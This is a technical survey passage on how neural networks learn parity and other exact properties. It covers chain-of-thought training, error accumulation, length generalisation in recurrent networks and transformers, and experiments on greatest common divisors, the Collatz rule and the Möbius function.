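A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps like these, which a model generates and uses as input before it answers. During training, the model usually receives the correct earlier steps instead of its own. This practice, called *teacher forcing*, keeps an early mistake from affecting the later steps of a training example. At test time, the model must rely on its own earlier steps.

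If the parity covers a hidden set of bits, a chain that adds those bits one at a time reveals the value of each, because the running parity changes when the added bit is 1 and stays the same when it is 0. With 64 input bits, each step then has only 64 candidates for the added bit, however many sets are possible.

### Proofs that training can find the steps

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) gave the first proof that intermediate steps make an otherwise infeasible task learnable, in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. The task is to compute the parity of a hidden half of the d input bits, which gradient descent can't learn efficiently from the answers alone. The intermediate steps give the parities of pairs of hidden bits, then of groups of four, and so on up to the whole set. With these steps, they prove that SGD with teacher forcing trains a simple recurrent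 network to any chosen error rate in a number of updates that grows polynomially with d.

For this to work, each step must depend on only a few earlier entries, because the bound on the number of updates grows exponentially with that number. In the parity tree, each step depends on two. Wies and colleagues extend the result to every function computable in polynomial time, if the training data include enough intermediate steps. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from answers alone. Gaussian elimination can learn parity that way, so parity is not one of them.

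Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove three results for the parity of k hidden bits:

1. Without intermediate steps, any gradient-based method of limited precision needs a very large number of updates.
2. With teacher forcing, a one-layer transformer learns the parity in a single gradient update.
3. If the transformer has to generate the whole chain itself during training, it can still learn efficiently, provided that extra data are used to check the intermediate steps.

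The design of the transformer helps explain why one update is enough. When bits are coded as 1 and -1, an attention head that gives equal weight to two positions outputs 1 or -1 if their bits match and 0 if they differ. A fixed function then maps 1 and -1 to 1, and 0 to -1, which gives the parity of the two bits. Training therefore only has to find which two positions to combine at each step.

Before training, the head averages all the earlier positions. The fixed function responds roughly to the square of this average, which contains the product of every pair of bits. One of those products is the right answer for the step, so the gradient favours that pair. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, calculate that in a transformer built from similar parts, the signal shrinks as 1/d^2, where d is the number of bits. At 100 bits, the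 signal is 1/10,000, ignoring constant factors. Without intermediate steps, the signal for a large parity shrinks exponentially.

A network can also learn the step from a different task. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer on parity with a chain of thought, but also describes a way to avoid this training. The transformer first learns "even pairs", the task of deciding whether neighbouring symbols in a string differ an even number of times, which is true exactly when the first and last symbols match. Checking whether two symbols match amounts to computing the parity of two bits, so the same transformer can solve parity if we apply it repeatedly and feed its answers back in.

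These proofs are about training, but Lintilhac and Shaikh find a similar gap in generalisation. Their bound on a transformer's error on new inputs grows linearly with the length of the string when the transformer writes out a chain of thought for parity, and exponentially when it does not. This bound relies on the same assumption about the trained parameters as their other bounds.

### Extra computation or extra training targets?

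A chain of thought could help by giving the model more computation, because it runs once for every entry it writes, and by giving it more training targets. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, separated these two effects by training four-layer transformers on parity in several ways, at lengths from 8 to 256 bits.

| What the network writes before answering | Training targets | Accuracy on new strings |
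|---|---|---|
| Running parities | Running parities and answer | 100% at every length |
| The same, but erased before the answer | Running parities and answer | 49.3% to 50.9% |
| Nothing | Running parities and answer | At least 99.7% in 15 of 18 runs, 50% in the other three |
| Fixed filler symbols | Answer only | 66% at 8 bits, 50% at longer lengths |
| Nothing | Answer only | 66% at 8 bits, 50% at longer lengths |

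The networks in the third row had to output the parity of the bits so far at every position, but they never read those outputs back. They did no more computation than the networks in the last row, yet most of them learned parity almost perfectly. Adding filler symbols gave networks more positions to compute with but no additional targets, and it didn't help. So the additional targets made parity learnable without extra computation.

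In the second row, accuracy fell to chance when He and colleagues erased the chain. This shows that networks trained with a chain had come to depend on it, but not that parity requires one.

The running targets probably help in the same way as the smaller terms in a staircase function, since each target adds one bit to the one before. Networks trained on answers alone reached only 66% accuracy on 8-bit strings, even though there are just 256 such strings and the networks would have seen each one about 6,000 times.

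Another experiment in the same study supports this. The task was to combine a sequence of shuffles of five objects. Every shuffle is either odd or even, and the combined shuffle is odd exactly when the sequence contains an odd number of odd shuffles. Networks trained to predict only whether the combined shuffle was odd scored 48% to 50% on sequences of 16 to 64 shuffles. When they had to predict the combined shuffle so far at every position, they learned to tell whether it was odd in 21 of 27 runs at lengths of 16 to 128.

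Extra computation matters for some tasks. When every shuffle was even, parity did not help. Four-layer networks without a chain failed at 64 of these shuffles, even with a target at every position, while networks with a chain were perfect up to 128. Computer scientists believe that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can combine such shuffles at every length. Parity is easier because it depends only on the number of ones.

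Ranga and colleagues saw a similar contrast at six variables, where networks learned the whole Walsh spectrum but not nonlinearity alone. One could also train a network on each stage of the fast Walsh transform. For six variables, the transform has six stages of 64 numbers, each the sum or difference of two numbers from the previous stage. A network that succeeded would have learned to carry out a known algorithm, which is a weaker result than discovering one from the answers.

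### Chains written in different orders

A chain can add the hidden bits in any order and still reach the right answer, but the choice of order affects how much data a network needs. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers on parities of 50, 75 and 90 hidden bits out of 100. They compared chains that all added the bits in the same order with chains that used a new random order for each example.

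The transformers reached 100% accuracy in both versions. With a fixed order, the number of examples they needed to pass 95% accuracy hardly depended on the size of the parity. With mixed orders they needed more examples, and that number rose almost in proportion to the size.

A fixed order is easier because a given step reveals the same hidden bit in every example, so the examples quickly rule out wrong candidates for that bit. A program that compared every candidate with every step would have at least a 99.9% chance of finding all 50 hidden bits from 23 examples, or all 90 from 24.

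When the order is random, the learner no longer knows which bit each step reveals, so the chain shows only how many of the hidden bits are 1. This count is still useful because each hidden bit correlates with it and the other bits do not. Joshi and colleagues prove that a simple algorithm based on these correlations finds the hidden set from a number of examples roughly proportional to k log d. The algorithm works even if an adversary chooses the order for every example and some steps are wrong.

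They also prove a lower limit on the number of examples for random orders, and describe the experiments as consistent with it. But as the parity grows from 50 to 90 bits, the limit falls from 17 examples to 7, because there are fewer ways to choose 90 bits out of 100 than 50. The rising trend in the experiments therefore resembles the simple algorithm's requirement more than this limit.

Intermediate steps help less reliably with some functions than with parity. Joshi and colleagues prove that another class of functions can be infeasible to learn when the chains of steps come from two sources that use different methods, even if every chain is correct and chains from a single source would be enough. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers.

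### Absorbing the steps into the layers

Writing a chain takes time, since the model has to run once for each entry. Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn from a chain and then do without it. Their method uses the parity tree, and it needs log2(k) layers and the same number of training stages. For 16 hidden bits, the tree contains eight parities of pairs, four of groups of four, two of groups of eight, and the answer. Training then has four stages:

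1. The transformer learns each result in the tree while it can read the correct results of the levels below.
2. Blanks replace the eight pair parities, so the first layer has to supply them internally while the second layer learns to combine them.
3. Blanks also replace the four parities of the next level, and the third layer learns its part.
4. Only the answer is left to predict, and the fourth layer learns to produce it.

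Earlier methods removed the entries one at a time, which would take 15 stages here. The proof requires one gradient update and somewhat more than d^2 examples for each stage. In an experiment with 16 hidden bits out of 30, the loss jumped each time more of the chain was removed, then quickly returned to nearly zero. The final network was 100% accurate on its validation examples, and each layer's attention concentrated on the two entries it had to combine.

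Much of the solution is built into the transformer. Fixed gates assign each layer to one level of the tree, an attention mask hides entries that a step should not use, and the function that computes two-bit parities is supplied in advance. Training also rounds the attention parameters to whole numbers after every update, which protects the layers that have already learned their part. Training only has to find the hidden bits, so the proof doesn't show that an ordinary transformer would learn a chain of steps in the same way.

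The networks that He and colleagues trained without a written chain also answered in one pass, and they needed neither stages nor a special mask. With four layers, a tree of two-bit parities can cover only 16 bits, but these networks learned longer strings, so they probably used a different method, such as counting the ones. Their task was also easier in one respect: the parity covered every bit, so there was no hidden set to find.

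### How errors build up

If a model writes a wrong entry and makes no further mistakes, every later entry is wrong, including the answer. A second mistake makes the entries from that point on right again. The answer is therefore right whenever the number of mistakes is even.

Suppose each of d steps has an independent probability e of being wrong. Before the first step, the running parity is certainly right, so the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong is 1. A mistake swaps right and wrong, so each step multiplies this difference by 1 - 2e. After d steps it is (1 - 2e)^d, which gives

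accuracy = (1 + (1 - 2e)^d)/2.

| Errors per step | 16 steps | 64 steps | 100 steps | 256 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.2% | 63.7% | 56.6% | 50.3% |
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 94.0% | 90.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.5% |

A model that gets 99% of individual steps right is only a little better than chance on 100-bit strings. To answer 99% of those strings correctly, it can get only about one step in 10,000 wrong.

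A chain can also contain mistakes and still give the right answer. If each step has a 1% chance of error, only 36.6% of 100-step chains contain no mistakes, and about a third of the right answers come from chains whose mistakes cancel out.

Wies and colleagues prove a bound that does not assume errors at different steps are independent. The error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps, each measured with the earlier entries correct. For 100 steps with a 0.01% error rate each, the bound is 1%, in line with the formula. At 1% per step, the sum is 100%, so the bound places no useful limit on the final error rate.

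A trained network's mistakes may not be independent, since it may fail repeatedly on the same kind of string. They can also be extremely rare. The accuracy of He and colleagues' networks rounded to 100.0% on 256-bit strings, which corresponds to at most about two errors per million steps.

Checking individual steps corrects errors with much less computation than repeating the whole calculation. If a model that errs independently on 1% of steps computed each step three times and kept the majority result, its accuracy on 100 bits would rise from 56.6% to 97.1%. A majority vote over complete chains would need about 300 chains to reach 99% on 100 bits, and about 170,000 on 256 bits.

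A shorter chain would leave fewer chances for mistakes, but the chain can't always be shortened. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Amiri and colleagues that the chain for parity must grow in proportion to the input's length. The proof applies to transformers with hard attention, so it doesn't contradict the success of soft-attention networks without a chain.

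However, several copies of a model can share the work. If each copy finds the parity of one part of the string and they combine their results in a tree, the longest sequence of dependent steps grows only with log d. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tried this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, but the tree consistently did better than the other methods, including a majority vote over separate attempts. The tree doesn't reduce the total number of steps, and a mistake in any of them still flips the answer, so its advantage probably comes from each copy making fewer mistakes per step on a shorter string.

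Language models do not always follow the formula. In tests by He and colleagues, Qwen3 models were given parity as a problem about a coin that someone flips or leaves alone, and could write chains of reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). The 14-billion-parameter model scored 99% with four moves, 93% with eight and 51% with 16. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 64%, 72% and 91%, and accumulating errors can't explain why it improved on longer sequences. When filler replaced the chains, both models scored between 44% and 56%.

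### Where the steps come from

In all of these training experiments, someone who already knew how to compute parity wrote the steps. When the parity is over a hidden set of bits, that person must also know which bits are in the set. The steps must also be small enough. On the task with even shuffles, He and colleagues found that chains with a result for every shuffle worked perfectly, while those with a result for every second shuffle left accuracy at chance.

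*Reinforcement learning* could in principle remove the need for worked examples, because the model generates its own chains and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. But rewarding only the final answer would bring back the original difficulty with parity. If the steps have different error rates, the formula multiplies a factor of 1 - 2e for each step. This factor is zero for a step the model guesses at random, so improving one step doesn't change the average reward while any other step is still a guess.

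A different problem with rewarding only completely correct chains is that a model may almost never produce one. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) studied this with 16-bit strings in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*. At each step, the model writes a bit of its choice, followed by the parity of three bits: its chosen bit, the next input bit and the previous parity. A model that guesses each parity gets all 16 right once in 65,536 attempts on average.

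A Llama model with one billion parameters was first trained on 1,024 worked examples, and then with reinforcement learning that gave a reward of 1 for a completely correct chain and 0.1 for one that only had the right format. The average reward stayed at 0.1. The model had learned the format from the worked examples but not the rule, probably because 1,024 were too few for it to learn three-bit parities.

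The model did learn when Amani and colleagues gave it the beginning of a correct chain and rewarded it for finishing the rest. If only the last step is missing, even a guess is right half the time. Their method gives less of the chain as the model improves, adjusting the amount separately for each example. With it, the model learned the task in under 700 iterations, while an earlier method that does not adjust the amount reached an average reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000. But both methods need correct chains, so the model still doesn't discover the steps on its own.

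## Does a network trained on short inputs stay correct on longer ones?

For parity, whether a network stays correct on longer inputs depends mostly on its architecture. Recurrent networks with a nonlinear update often stay correct on strings many times the maximum training length. Transformers usually fail on strings slightly longer than those in training, unless they write out suitable intermediate steps. Among linear recurrent networks, a newer and faster kind, some can't compute parity at every length whatever their parameters, while others can but don't always learn to.

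### One remembered value is enough

A recurrent network's *state* is the set of numbers it carries from one symbol to the next. For parity, the state can be a single number h that starts at 1. When the network reads a 1, h becomes -h, and when it reads a 0, h stays the same. On the string 1101, h goes from 1 to -1, 1, 1 and finally -1, which means the number of ones is odd. This rule works at every length, so a network that has learned it exactly doesn't need long strings in its training set.

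A network could instead add up the ones and check at the end whether the total is odd, but this method extends less well to longer strings. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that the total needs more and more digits as the string grows, and that the final check has to reproduce a function that alternates forever. If a network has learned to classify totals up to 40, there is no particular reason to expect it to classify 41 correctly.

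Nonlinearity has no solution like the one for parity, because no network of fixed size and precision can compute it for truth tables of every size, even if the network reads them one entry at a time. Such a network has a limited number of possible states, but the number of possible nonlinearity values grows with the number of variables, from seven at four variables to 29 at six.

### Why some linear recurrent networks fail

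Traditional recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step, which makes it difficult to process a long string in parallel. *Linear recurrent networks*, which include state-space models such as Mamba, avoid this problem. With one remembered value, their update is

new h = a(x)·h + b(x),

where x is the current symbol. The multiplier a and the added term b can depend on x but not on h. The parity rule has this form, with a(0) = 1, a(1) = -1 and b = 0. But the standard version of Mamba, like many similar models, allows only multipliers between 0 and 1.

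Grazzi and colleagues prove that the network then cannot compute parity at every length in finite precision. On a string of ones, the right answer alternates with every symbol. If a(1) is between 0 and 1, each change in h is a(1) times the previous change, so h keeps moving in the same direction toward a limit. With a(1) = 0.9 and b(1) = 0.1, for example, h goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on toward 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, h stops changing after about 150 ones, and the network then gives the same answer for odd and even totals. If a(1) is exactly 1, h becomes a running total, which eventually exceeds the available precision.

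The proof covers any fixed number of layers, so adding more doesn't help. It also covers networks such as DeltaNet, which multiply a whole list of remembered values by a matrix. For these networks, the requirement applies to the matrix's *eigenvalues*, the factors by which it stretches particular directions. In at least one layer, some symbol must produce a matrix with an eigenvalue that is negative or not a real number.

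The remedy is to replace the original multiplier s, which lies between 0 and 1, with 2s - 1. This extends the range to -1 to 1 without extra computation. Grazzi and colleagues tested the change on parity, one of several formal-language tasks that Delétang and colleagues proposed in 2022 for comparing architectures. They trained on strings of 3 to 40 bits and tested on strings of 40 to 256 bits.

| Model | Accuracy on longer strings |
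|---|---|
| Transformer | 51% |
| mLSTM (linear) | 54% |
| sLSTM (nonlinear) | 100% |
| Mamba, multipliers from 0 to 1 | 50% |
| Mamba, multipliers from -1 to 1 | 100% |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues from 0 to 1 | 51% |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues from -1 to 1 | 100% |

The table converts the original scores, which put guessing at 0, to ordinary accuracy. Each score is the best of three runs, so the perfect scores show that training can find a rule that extends to longer strings, but not how often it does. The wider range also seems to do little harm in language modeling, where models with up to 1.3 billion parameters trained stably with it and performed about as well as the originals.

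### The sign change must respond to the input

Grazzi and colleagues' theorem leaves open whether the layer with the negative multiplier must also be one whose multipliers depend on the input. Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues (2025), in *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs*, asked whether a network could compute parity with these two properties in separate layers. An S4D layer can have negative or complex multipliers, but they stay the same for every input. In a standard Mamba layer, the multipliers depend on the input but are never negative.

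A model that combines S4D and Mamba layers can compute the parity of a string of ones, a task on which Mamba alone fails. An S4D layer that flips the sign of its state h at every step tracks whether the current position is odd. In a string of ones, this is also the parity of the string up to that position.

Khavari and colleagues prove that the combination still fails on other strings, such as 010101..., where the parity flips after each 01 block. A Mamba layer multiplies h by a(0)a(1) over each block. This product can't be negative, so h at the ends of the blocks settles down just as it does on a string of ones. The alternating S4D layer doesn't help, because every block ends at an even position. An S4D layer with a longer cycle could distinguish successive 01 blocks, but it fails too if we add zeros to make each block as long as the cycle.

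A single layer must therefore have multipliers that depend on the input and can be negative. Grazzi and colleagues' modified Mamba meets both conditions. The proof applies only to *diagonal* layers, in which each remembered value has its own multiplier and the values do not mix.

Khavari and colleagues trained two-layer models on strings of eight bits and tested them on strings of up to 10,000. Mamba, S4D and a model combining the two all scored at least 99.7% on the training strings and 50% on longer ones. The training scores mean little, since there are only 256 strings of eight bits. An ordinary nonlinear recurrent network trained on the same short strings scored 100% on both.

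### Do errors in the state accumulate?

A trained network rarely learns multipliers of exactly 1 and -1, so its state drifts slightly from the ideal values. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) studies whether the network corrects this drift or the drift builds up.

A linear recurrent network that tracks its states exactly provably can't correct errors that move it from one state toward another. In the parity rule, each 1 in the input multiplies the state h by -1, so two 1s should leave the answer unchanged. If h is 1.1 instead of 1, two 1s take it to -1.1 and back to 1.1, and the error remains. A multiplier of -0.9 would shrink the error, but it would also shrink the gap between the odd and even states by the same factor. More generally, if a linear update returns two states to themselves, it preserves the difference between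 them, and therefore any error in that direction.

A nonlinear update can correct errors while keeping the states apart. Suppose reading a 1 replaces h with tanh(-2h), where tanh is a smooth function whose output levels off near 1 and -1. The two states are then about 0.96 and -0.96. If h is 0.8 by mistake, the next three ones take it to -0.92, 0.95 and -0.96. Each step reduces a small error to about a sixth of its size, because the update function is nearly flat around both states.

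Parity is a lenient test of error correction. It has only two states, and under the rule that changes h to -h, the answer stays right as long as h has the correct sign. Some errors also cancel out. If the network mistakenly adds 0.001 whenever it reads a 1, the next 1 changes that error to -0.001 and adds another 0.001, which brings the total error back to zero. But if the network adds 0.001 whenever it reads a 0, 1,000 zeros in a row move h from -1 to 0, where h no longer indicates whether the count is odd or even.

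Chung and colleagues trained networks to compute the running parity, starting with two-bit strings and increasing the length to 60 as the networks improved. They then tested lengths from 100 to 1,000 and recorded the greatest length at which accuracy was at least 90%.

| Model | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear recurrent network (tanh) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mamba with negative multipliers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
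| Linear network with gates that depend on the input | 1,000 | 700 |
| Mamba-3, which has complex multipliers | 200 | 300 |
| Standard Mamba | failed in training | 60 |
| Transformer | 60 | 60 |

These are the best results from 81 runs for each model and depth, covering three random seeds and 27 combinations of training settings. With the best settings, the tanh network and the Mamba with negative multipliers reached 1,000 bits, the longest length tested, on all three seeds. The two-layer gated network averaged 300 bits. Even at 1,000 bits, a model could pass with one answer in ten wrong.

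Results on a harder task show that the modified Mamba did not succeed on parity by correcting errors. When the networks had to track the order of three objects through a series of shuffles, the modified Mamba stayed correct for only 100 steps with one layer and 200 with two, while the tanh network still stayed correct for 1,000. Chung and colleagues also added noise to the stored state during this task. The nonlinear networks reduced the resulting error by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. The linear networks either amplified the error or shrank it along with everything else in their state.

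The researchers also measured how far the states for the same answer had spread, relative to the smallest gap between states for different answers. In linear networks, the step at which this ratio reached one half predicted fairly well how long the network would stay accurate (a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales). The theorem does not imply that every linear network fails early. The two-layer gated network also reached 1,000 steps on the shuffles, though its average over three seeds was 467.

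### When training misses a rule the network can hold

Li and Lu (August 2026), in *State Propagation Also Satisfies*, found much poorer results for a Mamba that allows negative multipliers. They trained several models to compute running parity on 16-bit strings, using five random seeds for each model, and tested them on strings of up to 64 bits.

The reported accuracy is averaged over all positions, which makes the results look better than they are. A model that is right on the first 16 bits of a 64-bit string and guesses the other 48 scores about 62.5%. These models all read from left to right, so later bits don't affect their accuracy on the first 16. We can therefore work out their accuracy beyond the trained length.

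| Model | Average over all 64 positions | Positions 17 to 64 only |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear recurrent network | 100% | 100% |
| Complex State Propagator | 78% | 71% |
| Mamba with negative multipliers | 66% | 56% |
| Transformer | 61% | 48% |

The transformer therefore performed at chance on any strings longer than those in its training set. The Complex State Propagator, Li and Lu's own design, stores information as angles. At 64 bits, it was perfect with one seed and averaged between 72% and 74% over all positions with the other four. The architecture can evidently represent a rule that works at 64 bits, but training usually produced a different solution that was perfect at 16 bits.

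The Mamba results may differ for several reasons. Li and Lu used one combination of training settings, while Chung and colleagues tried 27 and increased the length gradually. The shorter training strings may also matter. A 16-bit string contains about eight ones, and with a multiplier of -0.9 the size of h falls only to 0.43 after eight ones, so the answer is still easy to recover from h. After 32 ones, the size is down to 0.03. Training on short strings therefore does little to push the multipliers close to -1.

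In Khavari and colleagues' experiment, nonlinear recurrent networks trained on 8-bit strings generalized to strings of 10,000 bits. This fits the theory of error correction. A nonlinear network doesn't need perfectly tuned parameters, because it can repeatedly return its state to the right value.

### Why transformers do not extend parity

Chiang and Cholak's two-layer transformer computes parity at every length, but it shows how a transformer that is right on short strings can fail on longer ones. If one of its multipliers is off by 0.2%, it still gives the right answer for a string with 100 ones but the wrong answer for a string with 500. Longer strings therefore require more precise parameters, and training on short strings doesn't provide the information needed to set them that precisely.

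*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectured that transformers tend to stay correct on longer inputs when the task has a simple program in RASP-L, a small programming language modelled on the operations of a transformer. Huang, Yang and colleagues proved a version of this idea for a related language, C-RASP, in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024).

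A C-RASP program can count how many symbols so far meet a condition, can add, subtract and compare these counts, and can combine yes-or-no answers. It can compute majority with one comparison, between the number of ones and the number of zeros. It can also look at symbols a fixed distance away and use repeating positional information, such as whether the current position is odd, so it can tell whether a string has an even length. But it has no operation for telling whether a *count* is odd, and Huang and colleagues prove that no combination of the permitted operations computes parity.

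Their main theorem concerns an idealised form of training. For each length n, this training selects a transformer that is right on every string of up to n/2 symbols and is nearly as simple as possible. Complexity here includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the parameters, and how much attention depends on the distance between positions. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, the selected transformer is right on all strings of up to n symbols for every large enough n.

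The proof works by elimination. The program guarantees that a transformer of limited complexity can do the task at every length, and there are only finitely many different algorithms within that limit. Each wrong algorithm fails on some string, so training rules it out once n/2 reaches that string's length. Because there are finitely many to rule out, only correct algorithms are left once n is large enough.

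There is no such guarantee for parity. This doesn't prove that a transformer trained on parity must fail at twice the trained length, and gradient descent on a sample of strings is very different from the idealised procedure. The theorem also doesn't give the training length required for the tasks it does cover.

The predictions have still been accurate in experiments. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 simple formal languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The transformers generalised to the longer strings on the 13 languages for which the researchers found C-RASP programs, and failed on the four they proved have none. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that transformers fail to generalise to longer inputs on some tasks they can in principle perform, so C-RASP is a better guide to whether they will generalise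 than what the architecture can represent.

### Writing down only the changes

Written steps make parity much easier to learn at a fixed length, but whether they carry over to longer strings depends on their format. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, compared two formats, using E for even and O for odd. For the string 0010100, they are:

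- **Running parity.** The transformer writes the parity after every bit: E E O O E E E.
- **Changes only.** The transformer starts with E and writes a new letter only when the parity changes: E O E.

Both chains end with the right answer. Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with 25 million parameters on strings of length up to 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60. The models generalized to the longer strings when the chain recorded only changes, but failed when it recorded the running parity.

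The difference makes sense in terms of C-RASP. To write the next entry of the running parity, the transformer has to find the matching bit in the input, and the distance to that bit grows with the length of the string. With the shorter format, it only has to alternate between E and O and stop when it has written one more letter than there are ones in the input. For 1101, which has three ones, it writes E O E O and stops. It can determine when to stop by comparing two counts, and the last letter gives the answer, so it never has to compute whether a count is odd.

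The comparison is fair in that both formats used the same architecture and a similar search for good settings. But Kraus and colleagues report only the three best seeds for each format, chosen using validation data that included strings longer than those in the training set. The results therefore show that training can find a solution that works at twice the trained length, though a researcher with only short strings could not have selected the networks this way.

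The failure of the running parity is consistent with the success of He and colleagues with the same kind of chain at 256 bits, because they trained and tested their networks at the same length.

Kraus and colleagues prove that a chain of thought limited to a fixed set of symbols and C-RASP operations can solve only problems in a class called TC0. Computer scientists believe this class excludes some harder tracking tasks, but it includes parity.

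### Position encodings and loops

A transformer can fail on long strings because it has never seen the encodings of the later positions. Researchers can avoid this by starting each training string at a random position, so the network sees every encoding it will need. Kraus and colleagues did this for both formats, and the running parity still failed, so unfamiliar positions were not the only problem.

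Changing the type of encoding does not seem to be enough either. Huang and colleagues' theory covers learned encodings and transformers with no encodings. Kraus and colleagues use a separate 2025 result to argue that similar limits apply to two other common types, rotary encodings and ALiBi. The transformer in Chung and colleagues' comparison used rotary encodings and did not pass at 100 bits after training on inputs of up to 60 bits.

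Another approach is to let the network do more computation on longer inputs. A *looped transformer* does this without more parameters by applying the same layers repeatedly. For parity, each pass could process one more bit, much as a recurrent network does. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, vary the number of passes with the input and report that this greatly improves performance on longer inputs across several tasks. Their method is for tasks with a known step-by-step solution in which every step is a RASP-L operation. The network doesn't have to write out the steps, but the researcher must still know that repeating a suitable step solves the problem.

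## How well do networks learn other exact properties?

Many exact properties are easier to approximate than parity. A network can score well on a random test set by learning a rule that covers only the common cases, or something that merely correlates with the answer.

### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor of two integers is the largest integer that divides both, so for 8 and 12 it is 4. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023) trained small transformers to compute it from the digits of two integers up to a million, with new random pairs throughout training. In base 10, the best of six networks was right for 84.7% of random pairs. But it had learned only 13 of the answers from 1 to 100: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. It gave the largest number on this list that divides both integers, so it answered 5 when the right answer was 15, and 1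 when the right answer was 7.

An integer's last digits show whether it is divisible by each number on the list. Accuracy is high because most random pairs have a small greatest common divisor. The share of pairs with greatest common divisor g is about 0.61/g^2, so about 61% of pairs have no common divisor above 1, and about 84% have a greatest common divisor among the 13 answers on the list.

Lack of capacity doesn't explain the errors. In base 30, a network with fewer than 300,000 parameters scored 93.3%, and one with 714 million scored 93.4%.

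The choice of training pairs mattered much more. Charton first made one-digit integers as common in training as six-digit ones, then also made large common divisors more frequent, but kept the test pairs the same. The table gives accuracy, followed by the number of correct answers among the first 100.

| Base | Uniformly random integers | More small integers | More small integers and large divisors |
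|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6%, 7 | 94.4%, 25 | 16.5%, 17 |
| 10 | 84.7%, 13 | 97.6%, 48 | 94.3%, 65 |
| 31 | 61.3%, 2 | 97.2%, 44 | 94.4%, 64 |
| 420 | 96.8%, 38 | 98.1%, 59 | 96.4%, 88 |

In base 10, the second change added 17 correct answers but lowered accuracy by more than three points. Accuracy on random pairs is therefore a poor measure of how much of the rule a network has learned. (In base 2 it collapsed because the network saw too few pairs with no common divisor and never learned to answer 1.)

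With longer training, some networks added small primes to their lists, roughly in increasing order. One base-1000 network made no visible progress for about 30 million examples. Its accuracy on pairs with greatest common divisor 3 then rose from 0.2% to 93% within 1.5 million examples. Charton compares the method to a sieve. The method needs a new step for every prime, so a network that uses it never becomes exact for all integers.

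### Right arithmetic, wrong number of steps

The *Collatz rule* replaces an integer x with x/2 if x is even and with (3x + 1)/2 if x is odd. A *long Collatz step* starts from an odd integer, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd. From 7, it goes through 11, 17 and 26 to 13, using the odd rule three times and halving once.

In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained transformers to predict the end of this step for odd integers up to 10^12. They used about 300 million examples for each of 56 number bases. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32.

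The networks learned one combination of step counts at a time, in the same order in every base. Each additional step makes a combination half as common, so accuracy rose through a few fixed levels. Many networks in odd bases never got past the early levels.

| Combinations learned (odd rule, halvings) | Share of inputs | Bases that stopped near this level |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 25% | 3 |
| also (2, 1) | 37.5% | 11 |
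| also (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 56.3% | 5, 13, 19 and others |
| also (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 71.9% | 7, 21, 27 and others |

In over 90% of errors, the network did the right arithmetic for the wrong number of steps. For example, starting from 5, the odd rule gives 8, and halving that three times gives 1. A network that has learned to halve only once outputs 4 instead.

The base-24 network was 99.7% accurate but made the same kind of mistake. It was wrong on every test integer that needed the odd rule 11 times or more, which is about one odd integer in 1,024. When all run lengths from 1 to 16 were equally common in training, its accuracy rose to 100% after rounding, but accuracy in every odd base fell to 1.1% or less.

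Networks often did worse when they predicted only the two step counts than when they predicted the full calculation. In base 46, they scored 56% on the counts alone and 89% on the full calculation. In odd bases, when asked for only the counts, they always answered (1, 1). Charton and Narayanan suspect that this answer is hard to improve on gradually because it gets at least one of the two counts right for 75% of inputs. The Walsh spectrum was likewise easier to learn than nonlinearity alone. But predicting more detailed answers doesn't always help. In bases that are powers of two, where the counts can be read from the last digits, networks predicted the counts perfectly.

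### Learning a correlate of the answer

The *Möbius function* is 0 for an integer divisible by the square of a prime. For other integers, it is 1 if the number of prime factors is even and -1 if it is odd. For example, it is 0 for 12, 1 for 6 and -1 for 30.

In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained transformers on 1.8 million integers up to 10^13 to predict the Möbius function, which is 0 if an integer has a square factor greater than 1, and otherwise 1 or -1. The input gave each integer's remainders on division by the first 100 primes, which makes it hard to check for square factors such as 4. The networks were right 51.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% for always answering 0. When they only had to predict whether the value was 0, they were right 70.6% of the time, compared with 60.8% for always answering no.

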